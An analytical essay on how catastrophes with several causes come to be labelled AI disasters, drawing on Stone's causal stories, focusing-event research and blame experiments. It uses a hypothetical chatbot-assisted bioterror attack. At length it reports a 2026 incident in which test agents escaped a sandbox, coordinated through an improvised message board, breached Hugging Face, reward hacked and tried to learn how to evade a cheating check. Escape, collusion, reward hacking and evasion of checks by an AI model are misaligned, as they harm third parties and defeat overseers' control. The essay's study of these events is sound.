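# When a catastrophe counts as an AI disaster: causal stories, blame and jurisdiction

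## Catastrophes with several causes, and why the label matters

Disasters seldom have a single cause. In an earthquake, for example, people die when buildings collapse because builders ignored the building code or the state never wrote one. Journalists and officials tend to name an event after one of its causes, and the name influences who investigates it and what they try to change. A hybrid catastrophe is a disaster to which an artificial intelligence (AI) system and at least one other recognised cause contributed, such as a pathogen, an attacker or a government's error. Whether people regard such an event as an AI disaster depends only partly on what the AI system did.

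Disaster researchers have begun to classify disasters with several causes. Pouresmaeil, Afroogh and Jiao (2025), in *Mapping out AI Functions in Intelligent Disaster (Mis)Management and AI-Caused Disasters*, divide disasters into natural, human-caused, technological and AI-caused, and then combine these classes. Their table lists the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident as natural, human-caused and technological, because an earthquake and tsunami started it and human error and inadequate safety protocols made it worse. Their examples of combinations with AI are all hypothetical, because they knew of no widely publicised disaster that AI had caused, alone or with something else. In one example, an AI system gives bad advice after a hurricane, and in another, an AI system malfunctions while running a power plant. The examples are also narrow, since none involves an AI system helping a person to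 do harm. The researchers concede that the classes are not rigid, and that a cyberattack may count as technological or human-caused depending on the context.

### One event, four names

Suppose four people with a political grievance and little laboratory experience want to start an epidemic. Over eight months they consult a commercial chatbot, which explains what they do not understand and helps them work out why their attempts fail. They steal their starting material from a research laboratory that government inspectors had not visited for three years, although the law required annual visits. They release the pathogen in a large city, and it spreads to a dozen countries and kills tens of thousands of people. Doctors take weeks to suspect that somebody released it on purpose, and the police take months to find the conversations with the chatbot.

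The event is a pandemic, since an infectious disease has crossed borders and made a great many people ill. It is also a terrorist attack, because the four attackers meant to kill for a political end. A lawyer for the victims could call it a regulatory failure and point to the missed inspections, and anyone who reads the chat records could call it an AI disaster. These descriptions are compatible, and a person who knew every fact of the case could still hesitate over which to use.

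Much of the confusion goes away if we separate three questions: what caused the event, who is at fault, and what people call it.

Attribution is a factual finding about what caused an event. A common test is whether the event would have happened without a given factor. This one would not have happened without the four attackers, and probably not without the lapse in inspection. The chatbot's role is harder to judge, because the group might have found the same help in textbooks or from a trained acquaintance. The chatbot's counterfactual contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Several causes can pass the test, so even a perfect investigation may not identify a single main cause.

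Blame is the judgement that someone or something is at fault, and it requires a standard of conduct as well as a cause. The pathogen is a cause, but nobody blames it. The inspectors are criticised for doing nothing. The company that developed the chatbot's model might be at fault for weak safeguards even if the attackers would have succeeded without its product. Pouresmaeil and colleagues list AI incidents, including the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and say that in some of them the fault may lie in the developers' algorithms or data. Officials can shift culpability from human failings to chance by presenting a disaster as unforeseeable, as DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) explain in *During Disaster*, drawing on the political scientist Deborah Stone.

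The headline cause of an event is the cause that news media and officials come to name it after. They may choose it before any investigator has reported, as they did in the United States in November 2026. On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, stopped flights nationwide, three days after extending an AI traffic-management tool to the whole country. That same day, while the cause was still unknown, Tangermann (2026) put the tool in the headline of *Entire US Airspace Shut Down Days After the FAA Rolled Out*, with a question mark. The FAA then traced the failure to a router upgrade in Arkansas, although The New Republic's *Trump Demands More Money to Fix Flight Issues* cites an airline consultant who found it implausible that one router could take down a national network. According to Jalopnik's *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide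 Ground Stop*, the agency blamed the contractor that operates the network, while the transportation secretary asked Congress for $50 billion to modernise the system. Ten days after the shutdown, The Week's *FAA* (2026) suggested another name for it, "routine government failure".

### What the AI system did

AI systems can contribute to a catastrophe in very different ways. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, follows the 2025 International AI Safety Report in dividing AI risks into malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk. One of its examples of malicious use, in which AI enables a small group to engineer and release a pathogen, is close to the hypothetical. This division sorts events by how they begin. Asking what the system contributed is more useful for understanding what people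 will later call an event, because the answer affects what evidence exists and which humans stand between the system and the harm.

An AI system contributes least when it only supplies information, such as a factual answer that may also be in a library book. It contributes more as an adviser, when it responds to the user's own situation, finds the mistake in a failed attempt and proposes the next step. The chatbot in the hypothetical acts as an adviser for eight months. If its model runs on the developer's servers, the developer may have a record of the whole exchange. In the first weeks after the catastrophe, the developer may be the only party able to tell whether the chatbot only supplied facts or guided the work. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that private companies control most of the relevant data on AI capabilities and failures.

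AI may also be part of an official decision system, such as software that proposes targets to an army or routes to air traffic controllers. A commander or an agency is then formally responsible for the outcome, and the public has a familiar party to blame. Blame is harder to assign when an autonomous system takes a harmful step that no person chose. Wilkinson and colleagues, for example, imagine an autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target and sets off an international conflict.

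The most remote kind of contribution is a background condition. If AI tools find software flaws faster than people did, operators have to install patches faster, and a hurried patch may bring down a hospital network when no AI system is running there. AI contributed to that failure, but an engineer who reads the network's logs will find no trace of it. Dependence on a few AI providers, which Wilkinson and colleagues list as a systemic risk, is also a background condition until one of the providers fails.

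### Focusing events

Political scientists have long studied how disasters draw governments' attention to an issue. John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in a 1984 book on how issues reach the American policy agenda. As DeLeo and colleagues recount, he pictured three streams: problems competing for attention, policies proposed as solutions, and politics, meaning the balance of parties, the preferences of interest groups and the national mood. When the streams join, a window opens for advocates to push their issue onto the agenda. Statistics and reports on existing programmes often fail to get officials to look at a problem. The problem then needs what Kingdon called "a little push", such as a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's own experience.

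Thomas Birkland made the idea precise enough to measure. In *After Disaster* (1997) he defined a potential focusing event by several conditions:

- It is sudden and relatively rare.
- People can reasonably regard it as harmful, or as revealing the possibility of future harm.
- The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable area or community.
- Policymakers and the public learn of it "virtually simultaneously".

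Birkland wrote "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will draw.

His comparison of oil spills with nuclear accidents suggests that the amount of harm does not settle the matter. A spill leaves oiled birds and blackened beaches, and hardly anyone disputes that it is bad. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress overcame a long deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 left no comparable visible damage, and supporters and opponents of nuclear power, who were already organised, argued about what it meant. Opponents took it as proof that reactors were dangerous, and the industry replied that the containment had held. The chatbot's part in the hypothetical would be more like the meltdown, because the evidence would be in transcripts, which people who already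 disagreed about AI would read differently.

A pandemic fits Birkland's definition poorly. DeLeo and colleagues found that COVID-19 was rare and harmful, but neither sudden nor confined to one area, and that American health officials knew of it before the general public did. Yet it dominated politics. The researchers counted mentions of emerging diseases in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* for each quarter from 1995 to 2020, and of the six sets of outbreaks they compared, COVID-19 had the largest effect on both counts, though they had only nine months of data on it. They concluded that a long crisis with rapidly rising case numbers can dominate the political agenda much as a sudden disaster does, and can open several windows for action over its course. Congress used the first windows for relief, passing eleven COVID-19 laws between March and August 2020. On the researchers'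 reading, none of these laws was meant to prevent the next pandemic.

The public would therefore learn about the hypothetical catastrophe in two stages. Everyone would call the outbreak a pandemic for weeks before anyone suspected intent. Months later, the police would disclose the conversations with the chatbot. That disclosure would be sudden, and most officials would hear of it when the public did, so it might satisfy Birkland's conditions better than the outbreak itself. DeLeo and colleagues' finding about repeated windows gives some reason to think Congress could still act on it. But the disclosure would have to displace the name "pandemic", which people would have been using for months.

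### What follows from the name

Each name in the hypothetical points towards different experts, a different first remedy and different institutions.

| Name | Experts whom officials would consult | Remedy nearest to hand | Institutions likely to lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Epidemiologists, virologists | Vaccines, disease surveillance | Health ministries, the World Health Organization |
| Terrorist attack | Detectives, intelligence analysts | Arrests, closer watch on extremists | Police, security services, prosecutors |
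| Regulatory failure | Biosafety specialists, auditors | Stricter laboratory inspection | The laboratory regulator, a parliamentary inquiry |
| AI disaster | AI researchers, specialists in testing models | Stronger safeguards, tests before release | Technology regulators, AI security institutes |

Some historical evidence suggests that framing has effects of this sort. The Chatham House paper studies three earlier crises and finds that framing shapes how large and severe people think a crisis is, and whose problem they think it is. British policymakers framed COVID-19 as a security threat and could then deploy resources otherwise unavailable to them.

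The WannaCry attack of May 2017 is closer to a hybrid catastrophe, because its causes were mixed. WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks files until the victim pays. It spread through a known software flaw, and investigators later attributed it to a group linked to North Korea. More than a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals found files encrypted, and some shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them early enough. People named the event after the malicious program, though they could have called it a failure of hospital management. The recently founded National Cyber Security Centre helped coordinate the response, and later reforms included a centralised response to cyber crises. The paper relies on desk research and interviews about a handful of crises, so it cannot show how the response would have gone under another name.

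Disagreement over the cause can also stall a response. Wilkinson and colleagues count contested attribution and scattered blame among the reasons why COVID-19 led to so few lasting international mechanisms. They advise governments to prepare to explain an AI crisis to the public, partly to avoid misattribution. That is harder when a catastrophe has several causes, because one official may blame the chatbot and another the laboratory, and both may have the facts right.

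The name given to a catastrophe affects the terms of the first official inquiry more than it affects legislation or policing. The COVID-19 laws of 2020 covered education, small business and veterans' affairs as well as health, and the police would hunt the four attackers whatever the newspapers called the outbreak. But investigators asked to explain a pandemic will request patient records and virus samples, and they may have neither the authority nor any reason to request the developer's logs.

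## How causal stories turn an event into a policy problem

Investigators who ask only for virus samples have already accepted an account of how the harm came about. In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (Political Science Quarterly, 1989), Deborah Stone calls such an account a causal story if it also identifies who is responsible and who should fix the problem.

Stone began with the old observation in political science that people put up with a bad condition as long as they attribute it to nature or fate. It becomes a problem for government only when they believe human action could change it. She argued that political actors create this belief deliberately. They describe a harm, trace it to what somebody did, and then ask the government to step in. One of her examples is Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). Many Americans regarded car crashes as bad luck or bad driving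 until Nader traced the injuries to how manufacturers designed cars. Congress passed a vehicle safety law the following year.

### Four kinds of cause

Stone sorts causal stories by whether somebody guided the action that led to the harm and whether somebody intended the result. The combinations give four cells, shown here with some of her examples.

| | Intended consequence | Unintended consequence |
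|---|---|---|
| **Guided action** | Intentional cause: assault, oppression, a conspiracy that succeeds | Inadvertent cause: unforeseen side effects, carelessness, neglect |
| **Unguided action** | Mechanical cause: machines, trained animals, brainwashed people | Accidental cause: weather, earthquakes, machines that run amok |

In an intentional story, people wanted the harm, or knew of it and carried on. *Developing Causal Stories*, a chapter of a public administration textbook, gives the example of cigarette makers who kept selling tobacco after they had evidence it was harmful. In an inadvertent story, the harm is a side effect of something people did for another reason. The textbook's example is the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, which Congress passed to close gaps in school achievement. Its emphasis on reading and mathematics drew money away from programmes for gifted pupils and marginalised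 art and history. In an accidental story, the harm comes from something that is nobody's fault, such as a storm, a flood or some illnesses.

Mechanical cause is harder to grasp because nobody guides the action, yet somebody intended its result. Stone applies the term to people and things that carry out another person's will. *Developing Causal Stories* quotes a 2002 book in which she describes things that have "no will of their own" but that humans design, program or train to produce certain consequences. An official who applies a rule without using any discretion also fits this category.

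The mechanical-cause cell is easy to misapply. In 2018, an employee's mistake led the state of Hawaii to warn residents of a ballistic missile that did not exist. Officials blamed the slow correction on a flaw in the alert system. The textbook treats this as a mechanical cause because a machine was at fault. Under Stone's two questions, it looks more like an accident or an inadvertent cause, since nobody had designed the system to frighten people.

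Machines therefore appear in both of the lower cells. A machine that does what its makers wanted is a mechanical cause, and one that runs amok is an accidental one, like an earthquake. The makers are responsible in the mechanical story but only unlucky in the accidental one, so after a disaster involving an AI system, much of the argument is likely to be about whether the system did what its developer had trained it to do.

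### The epidemic told four ways

The hypothetical epidemic fits all four cells. A prosecutor would tell the intentional story, in which the four attackers are at fault and the remedy is to convict them and watch similar groups more closely. A lawyer for the victims might also try to tell an intentional story about the developer, but she would need evidence like the cigarette makers' files, such as a memo showing that the company knew its chatbot was helping people make weapons and kept selling access.

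In the inadvertent story, blame could fall on the laboratory's regulator, which let inspections lapse, perhaps because it was short of staff, or on the developer, which released a useful product with safeguards that were too weak. Neither wanted anybody to die. The remedies are regular laboratory inspections and stricter product testing before release, and a government could adopt both.

In the mechanical story, the developer trained the chatbot to help anyone who asked, patiently and in detail, and the chatbot did so. The developer is at fault for what it chose to reward in training, and the remedy is to retrain the model or withdraw it. The story is a little strained, because the developer intended the chatbot to be helpful but did not intend the epidemic. A critic would have to argue that intending the helpfulness makes the company responsible for the epidemic too.

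Doctors would tell the accidental story in the first weeks, when the outbreak looked natural. Nobody is at fault for a new disease, and the remedy is vaccines and relief. The developer could revive the accidental story months later by saying that its safeguards had failed in a way no test could have caught.

### What the stories accomplish, and why some of them win

Accident and intent are the strong positions in Stone's account. An accused party will usually say the harm was an accident, and its accusers will say it was deliberate. The other two cells are fallback positions. For example, a company that cannot defend its claim of an accident can still say that it meant well and could not have foreseen the result.

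Stone noticed that if a manufacturer knows a certain share of its products will fail and sells them anyway, a critic can describe each failure as a calculated risk, which makes it seem less accidental and more deliberate. This argument is fairly strong against AI developers that measure dangerous capabilities before a release. A company that had tested whether its model could help a novice with a pathogen, and had published the result, would have trouble calling a resulting epidemic unforeseeable.

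Some harms fit none of the four cells, and Stone discusses these as cases of complex cause. Some come from technical systems so intricate that some failure is bound to happen, an idea she takes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on "normal accidents". Others come from large institutions whose habits produce a harm that no member chose, or from social patterns that reproduce themselves over generations. Such explanations may be the most accurate, but Stone thought them of little use in politics because they offer no single point of control and nobody who could plausibly take responsibility. This is a problem for hybrid catastrophes such as the epidemic. An honest report would describe how the attackers, the chatbot and the missed inspections interacted, and a legislator might not know what to do with it.

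People tell causal stories for four purposes, according to Stone. A causal story can challenge an existing social order or protect it. It can assign responsibility to particular people, who then have to stop what they are doing, compensate the victims or face punishment. It can give others the standing to fix the problem. And it can bring together people who had not thought of themselves as allies, by showing them that the same party harmed them all. In the hypothetical, families of the dead in a dozen countries have little in common until a lawyer tells them that one company's product helped to kill their relatives.

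Stone expected a causal story to do better if its supporters hold prominent positions and have access to the media, if it fits widely held values and the national mood, and if its remedy would not redistribute much wealth or power. Support from courts and scientists also helps, because both have recognised procedures for deciding what caused what, and it is the only one of these conditions that has much to do with whether the story is true. The conditions also favour the terrorist story in the hypothetical, because police and ministers would tell it in official statements, nearly everyone already condemns mass murder, and the remedy takes no wealth or power from any industry.

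### The Hugging Face intrusion

Stone wrote when a machine either did its job or broke down, but in July 2026 a group of AI agents, models that work through a task by themselves using tools such as a browser or a command line, did neither. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program and bring back a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet, and disabled some safeguards to measure what the models could do.

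The agents got out through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, and had internet access from 8 July. They found passwords and access tokens that people had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, gained administrator-level control of part of its infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed the attack, without knowing who had carried it out, and said it had reported it to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

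Attribution was therefore quick and came from the developer itself. The incident is a good test of Stone's typology because people could agree on whose system did it and still disagree about what kind of event it was.

#### An accident

Many early descriptions were accidental stories. According to The Record, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. The programmer Simon Willison tagged his posts on the incident "accidental-cyberattacks" (Willison, 2026). In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of 26 August, OpenAI called the models' actions unintended and attributed them to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events".

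It named three such events: some of the ExploitGym tasks were impossible, the models kept working on them for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew the models away from their assignments. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they improvised by writing notes into Artifactory.

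The word "rare" is hard to reconcile with the chronology in the same document. By 26 May agents in training had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked Artifactory out of service. The next day OpenAI's responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI patched the holes it knew of and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July. The agents started a new message board the following day.

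#### Negligence

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from this record that the company had "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. This is an inadvertent story, in which OpenAI guided the tests, did not want the result and could have prevented it. OpenAI partly accepts this story, writing that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders in charge of incident response had not grasped the significance of the message board.

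Negligence also requires a standard of conduct, so a court would ask what a reasonable company would have done after the alarm of 27 June. The case for negligence is weaker here than it looks, because few laboratories have run tests of this kind and OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorisation. But the company did not need a precedent to see the danger in an administrator-level break-in on its own network, and it restarted the tests within two days of discovering the break-in.

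#### A machine that did as its training taught it

OpenAI's report could also support a mechanical story. The agents were reward hacking, which means earning the reward for a task without doing the task as its designers intended. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that the training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied the answer and received a reward. In another task, the agent had to change the time on a social media post, although its interface had no such function. It gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time, and the training reinforced that too. Probing of this kind became more frequent during one training run that helped produce the research model.

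On this evidence, the models did at Hugging Face what they had learned to do in training. Stone's 2002 wording about things that humans train closely fits this case, except that OpenAI did not want the consequences. The company wanted the tasks solved, and it rewarded some solutions that it would have forbidden had it noticed them. The case therefore lies on the border between mechanical and inadvertent cause. If the fault lay in training, the remedy is to change what the company rewards; if it lay in careless supervision, the remedy is better alarms and people who act on them.

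#### The machines' own doing

Fortune (2026) said in late July that the AI had not known it was hacking and was only completing a task. It quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Within a month there was evidence against the claim that the AI had not known it was hacking. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

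According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they expected the results to be useful to the whole group and because they tended to help their "peers". One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents persuaded others that were running out of budget to sacrifice their own tasks in experiments the group could learn from.

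METR also differs from OpenAI on the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that they were looking for solutions to the test, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours they had found a way to generate the flags, but they treated it as a risk that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. On this reading, much of the attack on Hugging Face was an attempt to learn how to evade a check that, to METR's knowledge, OpenAI had never switched on.

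Stone's questions, applied to the agents themselves, point to intentional cause, because the agents guided the action and meant to get into Hugging Face's systems. Her table doesn't cover this case because it assumes that only people guide and intend. Extending it to agents would be of little use to a policymaker. People use causal stories to assign responsibility so that somebody has to stop, pay or face punishment, and an agent whose run has ended can do none of these. People in experiments do place some blame on machines, but any order to change the behaviour would have to go to OpenAI.

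#### Which story the evidence favours

The accident story is the weakest, because similar behaviour had occurred at least twice in the preceding weeks and OpenAI had seen it. The story that the events were the machines' own doing describes what happened from 8 to 13 July well but explains little about why it was possible. Negligence and faulty training together explain more, but outsiders are least able to check them. METR had agreed with OpenAI that its investigation would not cover the origins of the behaviour in training, the quality of the safeguards or the company's response, and the only detailed evidence on these points comes from OpenAI.

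METR discloses that it took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigators also write that they were aware they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations with a wider scope, to establish whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether the developer's remedies would work. Until somebody conducts such an investigation, the developer holds most of the evidence for the two stories most damaging to it.

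A complex story is also possible, because several parties contributed to the attack. Artifactory had flaws that its maker, JFrog, did not know about. Hugging Face users had left their credentials in public view. ExploitGym's designers had unintentionally included impossible tasks. The agents also passed through a sandbox hosted by the cloud company Modal. Modal's chief technology officer told Reuters, in a statement Willison quotes, that a customer had left the sandbox open to anyone on the internet. But of these parties, only OpenAI could have ended the attack in June by stopping the tests.

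### Whether an AI label leads to restriction

Calling a catastrophe an AI disaster does not necessarily lead people to want less AI or more tightly controlled AI. In the Hugging Face incident, the label was never in serious doubt, but people still proposed different remedies.

OpenAI first blocked ExploitGym from running, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model. It then cut back the network access of its research systems. But in the same report, OpenAI also argues for using more AI. It expects criminals and other attackers to adopt groups of agents like these, and concludes that organisations will need "deeper adoption of AI for defensive purposes". It recommends that they continuously use AI agents to attack their own systems, to find weaknesses before attackers do.

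These recommendations are consistent because they belong to different causal stories. In the passages on restriction, the danger is OpenAI's own model, which OpenAI can turn off, while in those on defence it is a similar model controlled by somebody who will not turn it off. The cause is called "AI" in both, but the remedy depends on who controls the system and whether a government can exercise authority over them.

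In the epidemic, what legislators could do also depends on how the attackers got access to AI. If they used a chatbot hosted by a company in a country with working courts, legislators could order the company to refuse certain questions or check its users' identities. If they downloaded a model and ran it on their own computer, nobody could recall it, and legislators might instead fund AI systems that detect outbreaks early or speed up vaccine design. Newspapers could call the event an AI disaster in either case.

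OpenAI has a commercial interest in the defensive remedy because it sells the models that defenders would buy. That is a reason to examine its argument closely, but not to dismiss it. Attackers do not need permission, and a hospital cannot wait for an international ban before securing its network. But the report's evidence does not fully support its recommendation. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also found that a second model checking the agents' requests would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These are the company's own tests of how well it can restrain its agents, and they do not show that Hugging Face could have kept the agents out by buying more AI.

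Stone's conditions give the defensive remedy a political advantage, because it requires no powerful company to give up revenue and it appeals to officials who worry about falling behind foreign rivals. Restriction has a better chance when the story has an identifiable culprit within reach, as the car manufacturers were in Nader's. OpenAI's summary post describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which presents the incident as a technical problem of the kind that AI laboratories are best placed to solve. In Stone's terms, the company that caused the harm has also put itself forward as the party to fix it. Some critics of the investigation's terms want an independent body to have that role instead, a change that would neither restrict AI nor involve buying more of it. The body would have powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board,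 which investigates American air crashes.

### Clear attribution and international agreements

One of the investigators who worked on METR's report, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the intrusion "a major warning shot" that might be the last. A warning shot is an incident that reveals a danger before the danger causes a catastrophe. Many people who use the phrase hope that such a shock would bring governments to agree on limits. If disputes over attribution hindered agreement after COVID-19, as Wilkinson and colleagues believe, a disaster with one clear cause should lead to agreement more easily than a hybrid one.

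Chernobyl supports the idea. A Soviet reactor exploded there in April 1986, and once monitoring stations in Sweden had picked up the fallout, nobody could doubt that a nuclear accident had happened. By the end of September, governments had adopted two conventions, one on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents and one on helping them. But these were modest commitments, and a convention on the safety of the reactors followed only in 1994.

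In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat with fallout. The source was never in doubt, but that was evidently not enough to bring about a ban on atmospheric tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did not agree to one until 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had given them another reason to negotiate.

Governments can agree on a response to an event before its cause is established. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Researchers had not yet established that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, had caused the hole. Negotiators relied on an older theory that the gases would thin the ozone layer gradually. The protocol at first required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs.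 In 1990, after measurements had tied the hole to chlorine from these gases, governments agreed to phase them out. Members of the World Health Organization likewise adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, although scientists still disagreed about the origin of COVID-19.

These cases suggest that attribution may affect how strong an agreement is more than whether one is reached. This is tentative, since the examples are few, people remember them because an agreement followed, and each agreement had other causes. CFC manufacturers, for instance, had begun to develop substitutes.

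A more basic objection is that people interpret disasters through beliefs they already hold. In experiments published in 1991, the psychologist Scott Plous gave supporters and opponents of risky technologies identical descriptions of breakdowns that had stopped short of catastrophe. Supporters focused on the safeguards that had worked, while opponents focused on the fact that a breakdown had happened at all. Both groups tended to become more convinced of their original views. The public had argued about Three Mile Island in the same way.

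The objection is stronger for AI than it was for the ozone layer. Few people had strong feelings about refrigerants before 1985, whereas companies, campaigners and politicians have argued about AI for years and already have their causal stories. The attribution of the Hugging Face intrusion was about as clear as one could hope for and included a confession, but observers still called it an accident, a failure of management and a warning of catastrophe.

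Attribution still limits what people can plausibly say. After METR published the agents' reasoning, it was hard to maintain that the agents had not known they were doing anything wrong. OpenAI's published chronology also made it hard to claim that nobody had seen the problem coming. In the epidemic, the chat records could likewise show exactly what the chatbot told the attackers, though not whether the attackers could have managed without it.

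## How people divide blame among a human, a company and a machine

Even with complete chat records, the epidemic would have several causes, but people usually pick out one as "the cause" and treat the rest as background. Psychologists and philosophers call this habit causal selection and study it mostly with vignettes, short invented stories that participants read before rating each party's role in the outcome.

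### Why people pick one cause

People treat only some of the conditions behind a harm as its causes. A lit match cannot start a forest fire without oxygen, but hardly anyone would say that the oxygen caused the fire. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observed that when a human act and a natural event both contribute to a harm, people favour the human act as the cause if it was free and deliberate. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports that experiments by Denis Hilton and colleagues, among others, later confirmed this. David Lagnado and Shelley Channon refined the idea in 2008, finding that people rate an act as more causal and more blameworthy if the person intended the result or could have foreseen it.

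On this view, the attackers are the obvious cause of the epidemic because they acted freely and meant to kill. The preference is little help with the chatbot, which is neither a free human agent nor a natural event.

The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe argued in 2009 that people also tend to pick whatever was abnormal as the cause, meaning either what seldom happens or what ought not to happen. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) retells a well-known vignette about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but both do. One morning an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. Participants tend to say that the professor caused the problem. They are less inclined to say so in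 a version where professors still take pens but are allowed to.

In another experiment, the assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while the professors always broke the rule against taking them. Participants still tended to name the professor. This suggests that a broken rule can affect people's judgments more than an unusual event does, which matters for AI because people use it every day but it is supposed to refuse certain requests.

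### A measure of causal strength

Icard and colleagues turned the preference for abnormal factors into a formula. They suppose that people judge a cause by imagining alternatives to what happened, and that normal alternatives come to mind more often than strange ones. Let p(C) be the normality of a factor C, from 0 to 1, and p(A) the normality of another factor A. The judgement then works in two steps:

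- In a share 1 − p(C) of cases, a person imagines C absent and asks whether the outcome would have failed to happen. If the outcome needed both factors, the answer is always yes.
- In the remaining share, p(C), the person imagines C present, lets A vary, and asks whether the outcome would still have happened. It happens only when A is there too, which is a share p(A) of the time.

Adding the two gives the strength of C when both factors are necessary:

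strength of C = (1 − p(C)) + p(C) × p(A)

Suppose the epidemic could not have happened without both the attackers and the chatbot. Very few people try to start an epidemic, so let the attackers' normality be 0.01.

| | Chatbot use is rare (0.05) | Chatbot use is common (0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the chatbot | 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.95 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 ≈ 0.11 |
| Strength of the attackers | 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.99 | 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 ≈ 1.00 |

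When chatbots are new, people see a chatbot used in an attack as a prominent cause alongside the attackers, but once everyone uses chatbots, they treat it as a background condition, like the oxygen in a fire. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost half of American adults had used a generative AI chatbot by June 2026. If that share is used to measure how normal chatbots are, the chatbot's causal strength is about 0.5, and it would fall as use spread.

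However, the result depends on how people describe the factor. Using a chatbot is ordinary, but a chatbot that coaches someone through making a weapon breaks its developer's own rules, and most people would think it should have refused. Under that description, the factor is abnormal and its causal strength is high again, no matter how many people use chatbots for everyday tasks. A developer would therefore gain from describing the attackers as people who used a common tool, while a critic would gain from describing the specific answers the chatbot gave them.

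The formula also changes if the chatbot was not necessary. Suppose, with the attackers' intentions taken as given, that both the chatbot and a trained acquaintance helped them, and that either would have been enough. The outcome would then have happened without the chatbot, and the chatbot's causal strength is p(C), which is 0.05 if chatbots are rare and 0.9 if they are common. In this case, the chatbot looks more like a cause when chatbots are common. Whether headlines stop mentioning AI as its use grows may therefore depend on how much difference the chatbot made to the outcome.

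Icard and colleagues tested this reversal, which was a new prediction. In their first experiment, 426 Americans read about two people, Billy and Suzy, and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Billy had caused the outcome. When the outcome needed both people, the average rating was 5.6 if Billy had broken a rule and 3.4 if he had not. When either person was enough, it was 3.3 if he had broken a rule and 4.2 if he had not. The reversal was the weaker effect, with a partial eta squared (a measure of how much of the variation in ratings the rule-breaking explains) of 0.05, compared with 0.27 when both people were needed. A second experiment with 370 people found the same pattern for improbable events, with smaller differences.

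These experiments tested whether ratings rise or fall, so the values of 0.95 and 0.11 illustrate the direction of change, not the ratings a survey would find. The model has no term for intention or foresight. It covers only cases where two factors, each either present or absent, together determine the outcome, whereas the chatbot in the epidemic may only have made success more likely. Icard and colleagues leave to later work chains of events, omissions such as the missed inspections, and structures with more than two causes. They also do not say how people combine the frequency of an act with its wrongness, so the model cannot predict how people will judge a popular product that broke a rule.

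### Control, and the wish to blame

The psychologist Mark Alicke's culpable control model, published in 2000, holds that people assess blame by how much control a person had over the harm. Carro and Lagnado set out the model's three kinds of control. Volitional behaviour control means the person acted freely and on purpose. Causal control depends on how large an effect the act had, whether it was enough on its own to cause the outcome, and how close it was to that outcome. Volitional outcome control means the person wanted and foresaw the result.

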